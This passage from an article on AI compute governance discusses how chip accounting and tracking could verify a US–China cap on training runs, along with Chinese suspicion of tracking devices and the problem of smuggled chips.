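The same methods could support an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose both promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H200 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach the limit. If each government could account for all but 20,000 of the other's chips, a secret training run on those 20,000 would take about four years to reach the limit. Neither government would have to find every chip to notice cheating in time, although faster chips and more efficient training methods would shorten the warning.

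American export rules let the United States check chips that it sells to others, but an agreement with China would require each country to check the other. China would want to see what American laboratories were doing, and the checks would have to include Chinese-made chips, which Nvidia's software does not cover. Neither government would trust a device that the other could secretly control, so the two would probably have to design the device together, or at least publish the design and let both sides take samples apart.

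Chinese suspicion is already an obstacle to chip tracking. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales to China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden "back doors", citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The complaint may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, but Beijing could reasonably worry about a device that reports a chip's position to an American company.

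Smuggling causes a more practical problem, because chips that reached China illegally appear on no official list and their owners have good reason to hide them. An agreement that starts with both sides declaring their chips would require those owners to admit what they have. The US government could promise not to punish them, but Congress might not accept that if it had just passed laws against smuggling.
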